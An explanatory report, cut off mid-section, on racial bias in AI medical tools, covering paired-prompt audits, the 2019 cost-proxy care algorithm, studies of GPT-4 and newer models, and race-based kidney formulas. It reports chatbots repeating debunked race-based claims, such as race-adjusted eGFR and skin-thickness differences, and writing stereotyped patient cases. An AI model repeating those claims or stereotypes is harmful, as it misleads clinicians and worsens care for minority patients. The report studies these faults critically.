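# Racial and demographic bias in AI medical diagnosis, and how to test for it

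## How a patient's race can change a model's answer

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer in text. ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on one. Patients ask such models what their symptoms mean, and doctors ask them which diseases to consider, how urgent a case is and how to treat it. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether the answers depend on who the patient is. They usually write a short patient case, called a vignette, and give the model two versions that differ only in the patient's race. The text a user gives a model is called a prompt, so the two versions are called paired prompts. The same method works for sex, income, housing and other attributes.

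Some of these audits found large differences, and some careful ones found none. The results vary partly because models differ from one another and change every few months, and partly because the word "bias" covers at least three different faults.

### What a model does with a case

Suppose a nurse types, "54-year-old Black woman, chest tightness for two hours, history of anxiety. How urgent is this?" The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all of these tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, then the model computes again, building the answer one token at a time. Many current models first write out some reasoning in the same way, so a word in the case can affect the early reasoning and, through it, the final answer.

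The word "Black" goes into all these calculations, and no separate step sorts the clinically relevant details from the rest. Whether the word changes the answer depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than chosen by hand.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the model gives "emergency" a probability of 70% and "routine" 30% when the prompt omits the word "Black", and 55% and 45% when the prompt includes it. If the software always picks the more likely token, both women get "emergency" and nobody notices the shift. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, as chat products usually do, about 45 of every 100 women described as Black get "routine", instead of 30.

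So a model's answer can also depend on its settings, the instructions a company places ahead of the user's question, and any documents the software fetches. A configuration is a model together with its version, instructions, settings and surrounding software, and a test result holds for the configuration the researchers tested.

### Where patients and doctors use models

Consumer chatbots reach the most people. OpenAI counts more than 300 million people a week bringing health questions to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026), up from 230 million in January (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). OpenAI's executives stress that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, but a quarter of the 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots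 for Health* said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information every month, up from about 17% two years earlier.

Minority patients seem to be at least as exposed as White patients to any faults in chatbots used for health purposes. Pew Research Center found that 29% of White adults, 35% of Black adults, 39% of Hispanic adults and 56% of Asian adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose, though the Asian figure covers English speakers only. The six-point gap between Black and White adults is small for a survey of this size. In a March 2026 KFF poll, Black, Hispanic and uninsured adults were more likely than others to have turned to AI for mental health advice.

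Doctors use models to help them make clinical decisions, which is called decision support. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the respondents, 17% used AI for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, and 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13%. The survey asked about AI of every kind, so the 17% may include doctors who use programs that read scans. The headline of AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* slightly overstates the result, because its 81% combines the 72% who reported at least one use with the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers.

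Those numbers look low compared with a report in The New York Times, *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026), that more than half of US physicians regularly use OpenEvidence, a chatbot for medical questions. The company says they asked it 30 million questions in one month. Both figures can be true, since a doctor who looks up a treatment on OpenEvidence may not count that as help with diagnosis. Hospitals are also adding AI to their record systems. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals had built in generative AI, the kind that produces text, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that go beyond answering questions and operate other healthcare software for care teams.

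Note writing is the least visible use. An ambient scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a clinical note for the doctor to review. Of the 2,784 US hospitals that keep their records with Epic, the country's largest vendor, 62.6% belonged to health systems that had adopted such a tool or were installing one by June 2025, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). But clinicians with access to a scribe don't always use it. One large academic health system gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025, and by the end of March it was used for only 20.1% of visit notes, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). A year later, 29% of physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online network for doctors, used voice tools like these. A scribe doesn't diagnose patients,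 but the next doctor works from its note, and another AI model may too.

### Race and ancestry

Race in a medical file is a social category. In the United States the patient usually picks it from a list, or a clerk fills it in. The Census Bureau, whose categories most American health statistics follow, treats race as self-identified rather than biological. It has long recognised five races (White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander) and has asked about Hispanic origin separately.

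Ancestry differs from race in that it refers to where a person's ancestors lived, which affects the genetic variants they are likely to have inherited. The variant that causes sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, is common where malaria was common, including much of West and Central Africa and parts of India, the Middle East and the Mediterranean. A patient with Sicilian grandparents may carry the variant but be recorded as White. The label "Black" also covers people whose ancestors came from places where the variant is rare.

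Race still carries medical information, mostly because it tracks income, neighbourhood, access to doctors and exposure to discrimination, which all affect health. Life expectancy in the United States in 2021 was about 76 years for White people, 71 for Black people and 65 for Native Americans. It can therefore be reasonable for a model's answer to change with race. For example, when a young Black patient has unexplained anaemia, it is reasonable to ask about sickle cell disease in the family, though it would be better to ask about ancestry directly. It is not reasonable to rate the same chest pain as less urgent because of the patient's race.

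### How race gets into the answer

A patient's race can change a model's answer through associations the model learned from its training text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in text that people wrote, such as textbooks, journal articles, news and forum posts. The model gets better at this by learning which words tend to appear together. Teaching cases on sickle cell disease nearly always describe a Black patient, so the word "Black" raises the probability the model gives that diagnosis. Some of these associations are medically sound, some reflect medicine that doctors have since abandoned, and some are prejudice. This training reinforces any of them that help predict the text.

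Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. OpenAI has hundreds of physicians helping to train and evaluate its models, Fierce Healthcare reported. This training can weaken a bad association if the physicians notice it. But a physician who sees only one answer about one patient is unlikely to notice that the model would have answered differently for another patient.

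Patient records can also change a model's answer, because they differ by race before any model uses them. Some of the difference comes from real illness and some from unequal care. A patient who sees doctors less often or is given fewer tests has a thinner record, where an undiagnosed disease looks the same as no disease. A model trained on such records learns to treat a missing diagnosis as a sign of health. The problem gets worse when developers train on a proxy label, which is something they can measure, such as cost, used in place of what they want to know, such as illness. Records also reach models as part of the prompt. Hospital software can pass a patient's chart to a model, and OpenAI announced that US users of ChatGPT could link their own records from July 2026. Even a model with no objectionable associations will give a worse answer if the chart it receives is incomplete.

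A prompt can also include a patient's race as an explicit label ("a Black woman") or contain an indirect cue that suggests it, such as a name or dialect. Deleting the race field from a file removes the label but leaves the indirect cues, so the model's answer can still depend on race.

### Three meanings of bias

Most audits look for race-dependent output, an answer that changes when only the patient's race, or a cue to it, changes. In a hypothetical audit, a model reads 100 invented vignettes about chest pain, each in a Black and a White version. It advises emergency care for both versions in 72 pairs, neither in 18, only the White version in 8, and only the Black version in 2. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision differs, is 10%. The gap between the groups is smaller, at 6 percentage points (80% of White versions against 74% of Black ones), because the two Black-only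 pairs offset two of the White-only pairs. Race may not have caused all ten flips, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The share of repeated runs of an unchanged prompt in which the decision differs is the model's noise floor.

Bias can also mean that the model is right less often for one group of patients, or makes worse errors for them. This is a subgroup performance gap. Measuring it takes a reference standard, the answer or outcome against which researchers judge the model right or wrong, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of a panel of doctors. A single accuracy figure can hide the gap. Here a model judges 100 White and 100 Black patients, half of whom have the disease in each group:

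| Result | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, and the model finds it | 48 | 42 |
| Ill, and the model misses it | 2 | 8 |
| Healthy, and the model clears them | 42 | 48 |
| Healthy, and the model raises a false alarm | 8 | 2 |
| Right answers in all | 90 | 90 |

The model is 90% accurate for both groups and misses four times as many sick Black patients as sick White ones.

The last meaning of bias concerns how a model depicts patients. Suppose half of the people with a disease are Black, but when a medical school asks a model for 200 practice cases of it, 180 feature Black patients. Students who learn from these cases may suspect the disease too readily in Black patients and overlook it in everyone else, even though the model has not misdiagnosed anyone.

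A model can be free of one of these faults and still have another. Cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection, causes redness, which is harder to see on dark skin. Suppose that doctors' notes mention redness for 90 of 100 White patients with cellulitis and 60 of 100 Black patients, and that a model ignores race and flags the infection whenever the note mentions redness. An auditor who swaps "Black" for "White" in these notes will get the same answer every time, for a flip rate of zero, but the model misses 10 of the White patients and 40 of the Black patients. Testing more pairs would not expose this gap, because both versions of a pair contain the same note, and the fault lies in what the note leaves out.

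A model can also be equally accurate for two groups even though its answers depend on the patient's race. Suppose it is tested on 100 cases, each in two versions that differ only in whether the patient is described as White or Black. It gets both versions right in 80 cases and both wrong in 10. In 5 cases it is right only when the patient is White, and in another 5 only when the patient is Black. Its accuracy is 85% for each group, so comparing accuracy doesn't reveal the 10 cases in which changing one word makes a right answer wrong.

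Paired prompts and accuracy checks can both miss stereotypes in how a model depicts patients, because both tests give the model patients someone else has described. The model that put Black patients in 180 of 200 practice cases had to invent its patients, and it could stereotype them while still judging every real case correctly.

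## The 2019 care algorithm, and why errors fall harder on minority patients

The best-known case of racial bias in medical AI involved risk-scoring software, not a language model. American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are scarce, so software identifies candidates by giving each patient a risk score computed from insurance claims. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

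### A score that predicted bills

The software read a year of each patient's claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted what the patient's care would cost the following year. Hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a high need for care, which made cost a proxy label for illness. This seemed reasonable because the programmes aimed partly to save money, and sicker patients do cost more on average. Cost figures also appear in many data sets and need no cleaning, as Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

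Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and bills of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically flagged everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th. The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions depends on doctors having diagnosed them, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

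The score looked fair when measured against cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A score is calibrated across two groups if patients with equal scores have equal outcomes on average in both groups. This score was roughly calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

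Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on transport, inflexible jobs, child care, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices. The bills show that Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if their illnesses often went untreated until they became severe.

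An auditor who changed each patient's race and reran the software would have found no change in its results, because race was not one of its inputs.

### Changing the label

The paper's headline figure comes from a simulation in which correcting the disparity raised the Black share of automatically flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded later, which no program can know in advance, so 46.5% measures how unfair the old score was and doesn't predict what a better one would achieve.

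To learn what a better score might achieve, the researchers trained three new programs on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the label. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each program ranked highest:

| What the program predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
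| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. Patients in that group then accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, which might matter to an insurer. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

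Obermeyer and other researchers later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises developers to worry about what an algorithm predicts, not which inputs it uses. It warns that an algorithm that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs (quoted in Manski 2021, *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*). That is probably right, but the choice of inputs can still reduce or worsen the bias. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, used an artificial data set that Obermeyer's team had released to mimic the hospital's records. They kept cost as the label but removed past costs, age, sex and race, which cut the inputs from 150 to 128. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more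 Black patients.

Their mathematical result shows why giving a model less information can help. Suppose two patients have the same recorded illnesses, but one has higher past bills because she sees doctors more often. Her past bills correctly predict higher future bills, but the other patient may be sicker, with illnesses nobody has looked for. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, when a model's prediction is linear in an input, developers should leave that input out if, among patients whose other inputs are the same, it correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the outcome they care about. Developers who use a proxy usually have no data on that outcome, so they have to reason about how the records came to be.

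Recorded diagnoses are another such proxy. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Its scores understate the true risk of diabetes in every group, but most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If a developer grades a language model against the diagnoses in patients' charts, the model can get a perfect score while missing the same patients that doctors missed.

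### Why the same error does more harm

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 5 of every 100 people with appendicitis to stay at home, whatever their race. The harm would probably still be unequal, because doctors have fewer chances to notice the mistake in patients with few routine appointments. In Obermeyer's data, Black patients had more active illnesses than White patients (1.9 against 1.2 on average), yet they made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 against 4.9 a year) and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

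Such errors add to those doctors already make. *Disparities in Diagnostic Timeliness and Outcomes of Pediatric Appendicitis* covers 93,136 children in 997 US emergency departments. Doctors diagnosed appendicitis late in 5.0% of Black children and 3.3% of White children, and 40% of the children with a late diagnosis had complications, compared with 20% of the others. In Brazil, Black patients with rare diseases also waited longest for a diagnosis, according to *Rare diseases in Brazil*. The racial gap in diagnosis may be getting worse in the United States, since the Commonwealth Fund, in its *2026 state health disparities report*, expects recent cuts to public health funding and insurance to widen racial gaps in access.

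A model trained on records of this care may fail the same patients doctors already fail. In *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, Nakagomi (2026) hypothesizes that the damage can then compound, because a model influences who receives services and developers may train later models on the resulting data. Nakagomi adds that a well-designed system could narrow the gaps in the same way.

Errors in small groups are also harder to find. The appendicitis study was large but included only 2,436 Asian or Pacific Islander children. Their odds of a late diagnosis were somewhere between 8% and 71% higher than those of White children, which could be a minor problem or a serious one. For the 20,312 Hispanic children, the range was narrower, at 3% to 29%. An audit with a few dozen patients from a group could miss a large gap. Researchers have also studied some groups much more than others. Obermeyer's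 main analysis compared only Black and White patients, and *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (Runquist, 2026) notes that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

Individual records can also be incomplete. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Black participants' records understated their family history of disease more than White participants' records did, and a model that ignored race underpredicted Black participants' risk.

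A good average can hide all of this because the largest group dominates it. White patients made up 88% of Obermeyer's sample. If a model were right for 95% of those White patients and 75% of Black patients, its overall accuracy would still be about 93%. A developer trying to raise that figure would gain about seven times as much from one extra point of accuracy for White patients as from one extra point for Black patients. The Framingham score, a long-established formula for heart risk, predicted well for White people of European descent but overestimated risk in others, according to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*. A model built around the majority can therefore overestimate illness in other groups as well as underestimate it, and overestimates can also do harm by leading to needless drugs and tests. Models that diagnose skin disease from photographs did substantially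 worse on darker skin, which Nakagomi attributes mainly to training sets full of lighter skin.

When many hospitals use the same model, they also share its mistakes. If each doctor misses 10% of heart attacks, and one doctor's misses are unrelated to another's, a second opinion leaves only 1% undetected. But if both doctors rely on the same model and it misses a case, the second opinion may not catch it. Real doctors' mistakes overlap, so the difference is smaller in practice, but it matters for a tool as widely used as OpenEvidence.

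Having a choice of vendors doesn't necessarily help either. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the Society of Actuaries judged the 10 most widely used risk algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Competitors therefore had reason to aim for the same flawed target. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same bias in models trained on nationally representative spending data. Language models might spread errors less uniformly, since hospitals use them in different configurations.

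Doctors did not undo the algorithm's bias, even though they saw information from patients' records and could choose whom to enrol in the care programme. This is a rare test of doctors' final decisions, which developers often cite as a safeguard. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the researchers could not distinguish this difference from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors may explain some of the gap between 19.2% and 26.9%.

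Doctors probably could not have noticed the bias from their own patients. A doctor with one Black patient who just misses the cut-off has no way of knowing that White patients with the same score tend to be healthier. The researchers needed the records of nearly 50,000 people to see it. Even publishing such a pattern may not be enough to get it fixed. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through a fingertip, miss dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, and each false reading looks like a normal one. Nakagomi notes that the fault persisted for well over a decade after researchers had documented it.

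### Whether a consistent model is fairer than doctors

Doctors have biases too, and two doctors may treat the same patient differently. So a model that applies one rule to everyone might be an improvement, even if the rule is imperfect. There is good evidence for the first claim, that doctors have biases. According to *Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, a systematic review of emergency care found that women and non-White patients were often at higher risk of diagnostic error, and a national study of heart attacks found that women were nearly twice as likely as men to get the wrong initial diagnosis.

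A model is also easier to examine and repair. Researchers can run it on thousands of records, find the fault and correct it for every hospital at once. The 84% reduction came from changing one label, and nobody can retrain thousands of doctors so quickly. Software can also expose unfairness in existing care. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a program designed to reduce racial disparities in the diagnosis of pain. In Obermeyer's simulations, enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have made the programme 29.2% Black, ten percentage points more than when doctors chose the patients.

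But the biased score was already consistent. It gave the same number to any two patients with the same claims, regardless of race. It failed because the same claims meant different things for Black and White patients. Consistency is therefore worth little unless the records describe both groups equally well and the model predicts the right outcome. A language model may not even be consistent, since its answers can vary from run to run.

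The way doctors treat White patients is also not always the right standard for everyone else. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* suggests that Black patients in emergency departments may get fewer unnecessary tests but have more missed diagnoses. A model that tested everyone at the rate doctors test White patients might catch more disease in Black patients but also give them more unnecessary scans.

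Obermeyer's figures don't show whether doctors working alone would have been fairer than the score, because these doctors saw the score's recommendations. The software prompted them only about patients above the 55th percentile, so they might never have considered a sick patient it ranked lower. A fair comparison would have doctors without the model, the model alone, and doctors using the model assess the same patients, then check each one's assessments against the patients' actual conditions and count the errors by group.

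## Race formulas and stereotyped patients in model answers

The 2019 care algorithm disadvantaged Black patients without using their race. A language model receives the patient's race whenever the prompt includes it, and in 2023 researchers began testing what difference that makes. One early audit asked chatbots about claims about race that medicine has abandoned, and another changed the race of fictional patients. Both found faults in GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. A third study found that GPT-4 diagnosed patients of every race equally well. The models are now several generations old, but later studies have reused the cases and methods.

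### Debunked claims from four chatbots

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) put nine questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Four doctors based the questions on discarded race-based formulas and on false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical trainees. The researchers asked each chatbot every question five times, and two doctors checked all the answers. Every chatbot repeated some debunked claims.

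When the researchers asked how to calculate eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, both OpenAI models sometimes recommended adjusting for race, even when the question didn't mention it. Some answers based the adjustment on false statements about Black people's muscle mass. Questions about lung capacity drew race-based answers only when they specified a Black man or woman. In one such answer, GPT-4 put normal lung function 10–15% lower for Black people than for White people of the same age and size. All four chatbots described racial differences in skin thickness that don't exist, but they rejected the old claim that White people have larger brains.

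The kidney and lung answers were mostly out of date. Kidney specialists recommended a race-free formula in 2021. The main American and European lung societies endorsed race-neutral equations only in 2023, the year of the test, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. If a model's training data covers decades of medical text, it will contain the old advice far more often than the new. Even the new advice can be muddled. The National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* gives the race-free formula but then lists race among its inputs, apparently a leftover from the 2009 version.

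Nine questions can't establish how common such answers were. Omiye and colleagues counted any harmful answer as notable, and some of their questions invited one, such as "Tell me about skin thickness differences between Black and white skin," which presupposes differences. The kidney question is better evidence because it is neutral and doctors do ask it. Five runs may also be too few, since if a chatbot gives a bad answer one time in ten, five runs will miss it 59% of the time.

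### GPT-4 in four clinical tasks

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on tasks a hospital or medical school might give it.

Researchers asked GPT-4 to write practice cases for 18 diagnoses, using ten differently worded prompts 100 times each. The racial mix of the 1,000 patients per diagnosis differed significantly from US statistics for all 18. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black people and in women. GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of 1,000 sarcoidosis cases, and a Black woman in 810. It generally wrote too few Hispanic and Asian patients, but wrote too many of them in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they fit a stereotype.

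Simple instructions didn't fix this. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group changed little, and telling it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease. When the prompt mentioned that the user taught in Canada, GPT-4 generated more White patients for most diseases, although Zack and colleagues cite research that ranks Canada as more racially diverse than the United States.

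A teacher who needs a single sarcoidosis case might also reasonably choose a Black woman. The problem arises when a model answers a thousand separate requests with the same typical patient.

To test diagnosis, Zack and colleagues chose 19 cases from NEJM Healer, a training tool for doctors, in which race and sex should not affect the list of likely diseases. They ran each case through GPT-4 25 times for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, asking for the ten most likely diagnoses in order. In 7 of the 19 cases, the rank of the experts' top diagnosis shifted significantly with race or sex. The most troubling case was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever). GPT-4 ranked this diagnosis first every time for White patients, but in only 42 of 50 runs for Black men and 32 of 50 for Hispanic and for Asian men. In the other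 runs it put gonorrhoea of the throat first.

Other shifts probably mattered less. In a case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety higher for women than for men, with an average rank of 7.5 versus 8.6. But the embolism's average rank was 1.0, so a doctor would have seen the right diagnosis at the top of the list for either sex. No group fared worst in every case, so an overall accuracy score could have hidden the sore throat result.

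GPT-4 also recommended tests and treatment for the same 19 cases. It suggested advanced imaging, such as a CT or MRI scan, for 34% of Black patients and 43% of White patients. Race should not have mattered, since the cases were the same. But the study had no reference standard for who needed a scan, so GPT-4 may have recommended too few scans for Black patients, too many for White patients, or both. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important in 58% of runs for a woman and 71% for a man.

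In the last task, GPT-4 read eight vignettes from a study of bias among nurses and rated statements about the patients from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Its ratings differed significantly by race or sex for 5 of 22 statements, in no consistent direction. Ratings for the statement that the patient was exaggerating their pain were highest for White men (3.84) and lowest for Black women (2.24), the reverse of the familiar prejudice. Yet GPT-4 rated Black men as more likely than women of any group to be abusing Percocet, an opioid painkiller (2.80 against 2.20 to 2.36), though these Percocet averages all lean towards "disagree". Perhaps OpenAI's training against well-known stereotypes had overcorrected some of them and missed others, but the ratings alone can't confirm this.

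### Why another study found no difference

Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 on 15 March 2023, the day after its release. They used 45 short cases from earlier research on symptom checkers, each with a known diagnosis and triage level. GPT-4 got 44 diagnoses right when the prompt left out race, and all 45 when the researchers added that the patient was Black, White, Asian or Hispanic. Its triage was right in 30 cases without race, 30 each for White and Asian patients, and 28 each for Black and Hispanic patients.

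That gap of two cases is not evidence of bias. The researchers ran their prompts three times, and GPT-4's triage decision changed at least once in 9 of the 45 cases, even though nothing about the patient had changed.

But the study would have missed quite a large effect. To produce a statistically significant result, adding a patient's race would have had to make at least six correct triage decisions wrong and improve none, a change of 13 percentage points. The diagnoses were also too easy to reveal much, since GPT-4 got nearly all of them right. Ito and colleagues scored only the first diagnosis, so they would have missed a change lower down the list, like the one Zack and colleagues saw for panic and anxiety. Their wording, "Notice that the patient in the vignette is Black", also draws attention to race in a way that a medical note wouldn't.

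GPT-4 also made different errors for White and Asian patients, although it scored 30 out of 45 for both. It rated three of the 15 emergencies as less urgent than they were when the patient was White, and none when the patient was Asian. The difference may well be due to chance, because there were so few cases and the triage decisions were so unstable.

The two studies are compatible. Zack and colleagues used harder cases and found no significant racial difference in the top diagnosis in 13 of 19. Together, the results suggest that GPT-4 handled textbook cases much the same for all patients, but that race could change its answer when several diagnoses were plausible.

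### Whole reports with invented details

A model has more room to stereotype patients when it writes at length. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took descriptions of 200 patients from published case reports, removed any mention of race and inserted one of four racial groups. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote a report on each patient, including the treatment, the cost and the days in hospital.

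In GPT-3.5's reports on Black and White versions of the same patients, the White version had the higher predicted cost 59% of the time and the longer predicted hospital stay 58.5% of the time. Members of the research team read a sample of the reports and found marked racial differences in diagnosis for 21 of the 200 patients. Some reports also included invented histories, such as a safari in South Africa for Black men. GPT-4's cost predictions were more even, but that may have been partly because 29% of them were inconclusive, compared with 16% for GPT-3.5.

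Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5's predictions of survival, using only patients who had died. The model predicted death for 61.3% of Black patients and 56.9% of White patients, so it was slightly more accurate for Black patients. Yang and colleagues interpret the gap as undue optimism about White patients, which is doubtful. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gap could also be due to chance.

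### Newer models, same stereotypes

Models that write out their reasoning before answering do better on many medical tests, so they might also stereotype less. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, checked this by repeating Zack's case-writing test with two such models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. The models wrote 36,000 cases in total. The researchers subtracted each group's real share of patients from its share in the cases, and treated a gap of more than 20 percentage points as serious.

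| Result across 18 diseases | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases with a serious gap for at least one racial group | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Diseases with a serious gap by sex | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Median excess of Black patients, in percentage points | 15 | 44 | 31 |

The reasoning may have made things worse. Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases and found that it picked the patient's race by recalling that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without recalling how much more. Twenty cases are too few to prove the point. The GPT-4 figures also come from Zack's original runs, which used slightly different prompts, but the newer prompts specified a US population, which should have helped the newer models match US statistics.

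Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on writing cases and ranking diagnoses. Each model wrote 100 cases for each of ten diseases, with instructions to follow the real racial distribution and avoid stereotypes. All five still got the racial mix significantly wrong for all ten diseases. The task is hard partly because a model writing one patient at a time has no record of the others, so it can match a distribution only by choosing at random in the right proportions. A medical school could avoid the problem by drawing each patient's race at random from real statistics and asking the model to write the rest of the case.

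To test diagnosis, Xing and Gouliev took ten of Zack's emergency cases and ran each one ten times for each of four racial groups. They compared every pair of groups in every case, for 60 comparisons per model. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed 2, Llama 3.3 showed 4 and Grok 3 showed 8. About three of 60 tests would be significant by chance even if race had no effect, so only Grok 3's result stands out. With ten runs per group, the study could have missed smaller effects.

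GPT-4.1 wrote stereotyped patients for every disease, but its ranking of diagnoses did not differ significantly by race. Stereotyping in written cases is therefore weak evidence that a model will misdiagnose patients.

Xing and Gouliev also connected DeepSeek V3 to a web search and a library of real cases with experts' diagnoses. The average difference in rank between racial groups fell from 0.26 to 0.16, but the number of significant comparisons rose from none to one. They don't report keeping the test cases out of the library. If the library included them, the system could have looked up the answers.

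### One blood test, three kidney estimates

So far, this report has counted a change in the answer against the model. Whether it should depends on whether the change is medically justified. The kidney formula that the chatbots got wrong is a good example because anyone can check the arithmetic.

Muscles produce a waste product called creatinine, which healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Formulas combine its level with the patient's age and sex to give the eGFR, in millilitres filtered per minute for a body of standard size. A healthy adult under 60 scores above 90. Take a man of 55 whose creatinine is 3.6 milligrams per decilitre:

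| Formula | Calculation | eGFR |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, not recorded as Black | 141 × (3.6 ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^55 | 17.9 |
| 2009, recorded as Black | the same, × 1.159 | 20.8 |
| 2021, any race | 142 × (3.6 ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^55 | 19.1 |

Poff (2022) explains in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* that patients on the US kidney transplant list start to build up waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20 or below, or when they begin dialysis. Under the 2009 formula, a 55-year-old man would have reached that eGFR at a creatinine level of about 3.3 if his record did not list him as Black, but only at about 3.7 if it did. At a level between the two, his recorded race would have determined whether his waiting time started. The 2021 formula sets the level at about 3.5 regardless of race.

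The national transplant network, OPTN, barred race-based formulas from July 2022, so a chatbot that recommended the race adjustment in the summer of 2023 was giving advice that transplant programmes had been forbidden to follow for a year. OPTN then made hospitals restore lost waiting time to Black candidates who had scored above 20 with the adjustment but would have scored 20 or less without it. OPTN (2025) kept this rule in place. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 extra years of waiting time, HealthDay (2026) reported. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, with no significant change among other candidates.

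That seems to settle the matter in favour of ignoring race, but the race-free formula has errors of its own. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, from the US government's kidney research institute, compares the formulas with direct measurements of kidney function:

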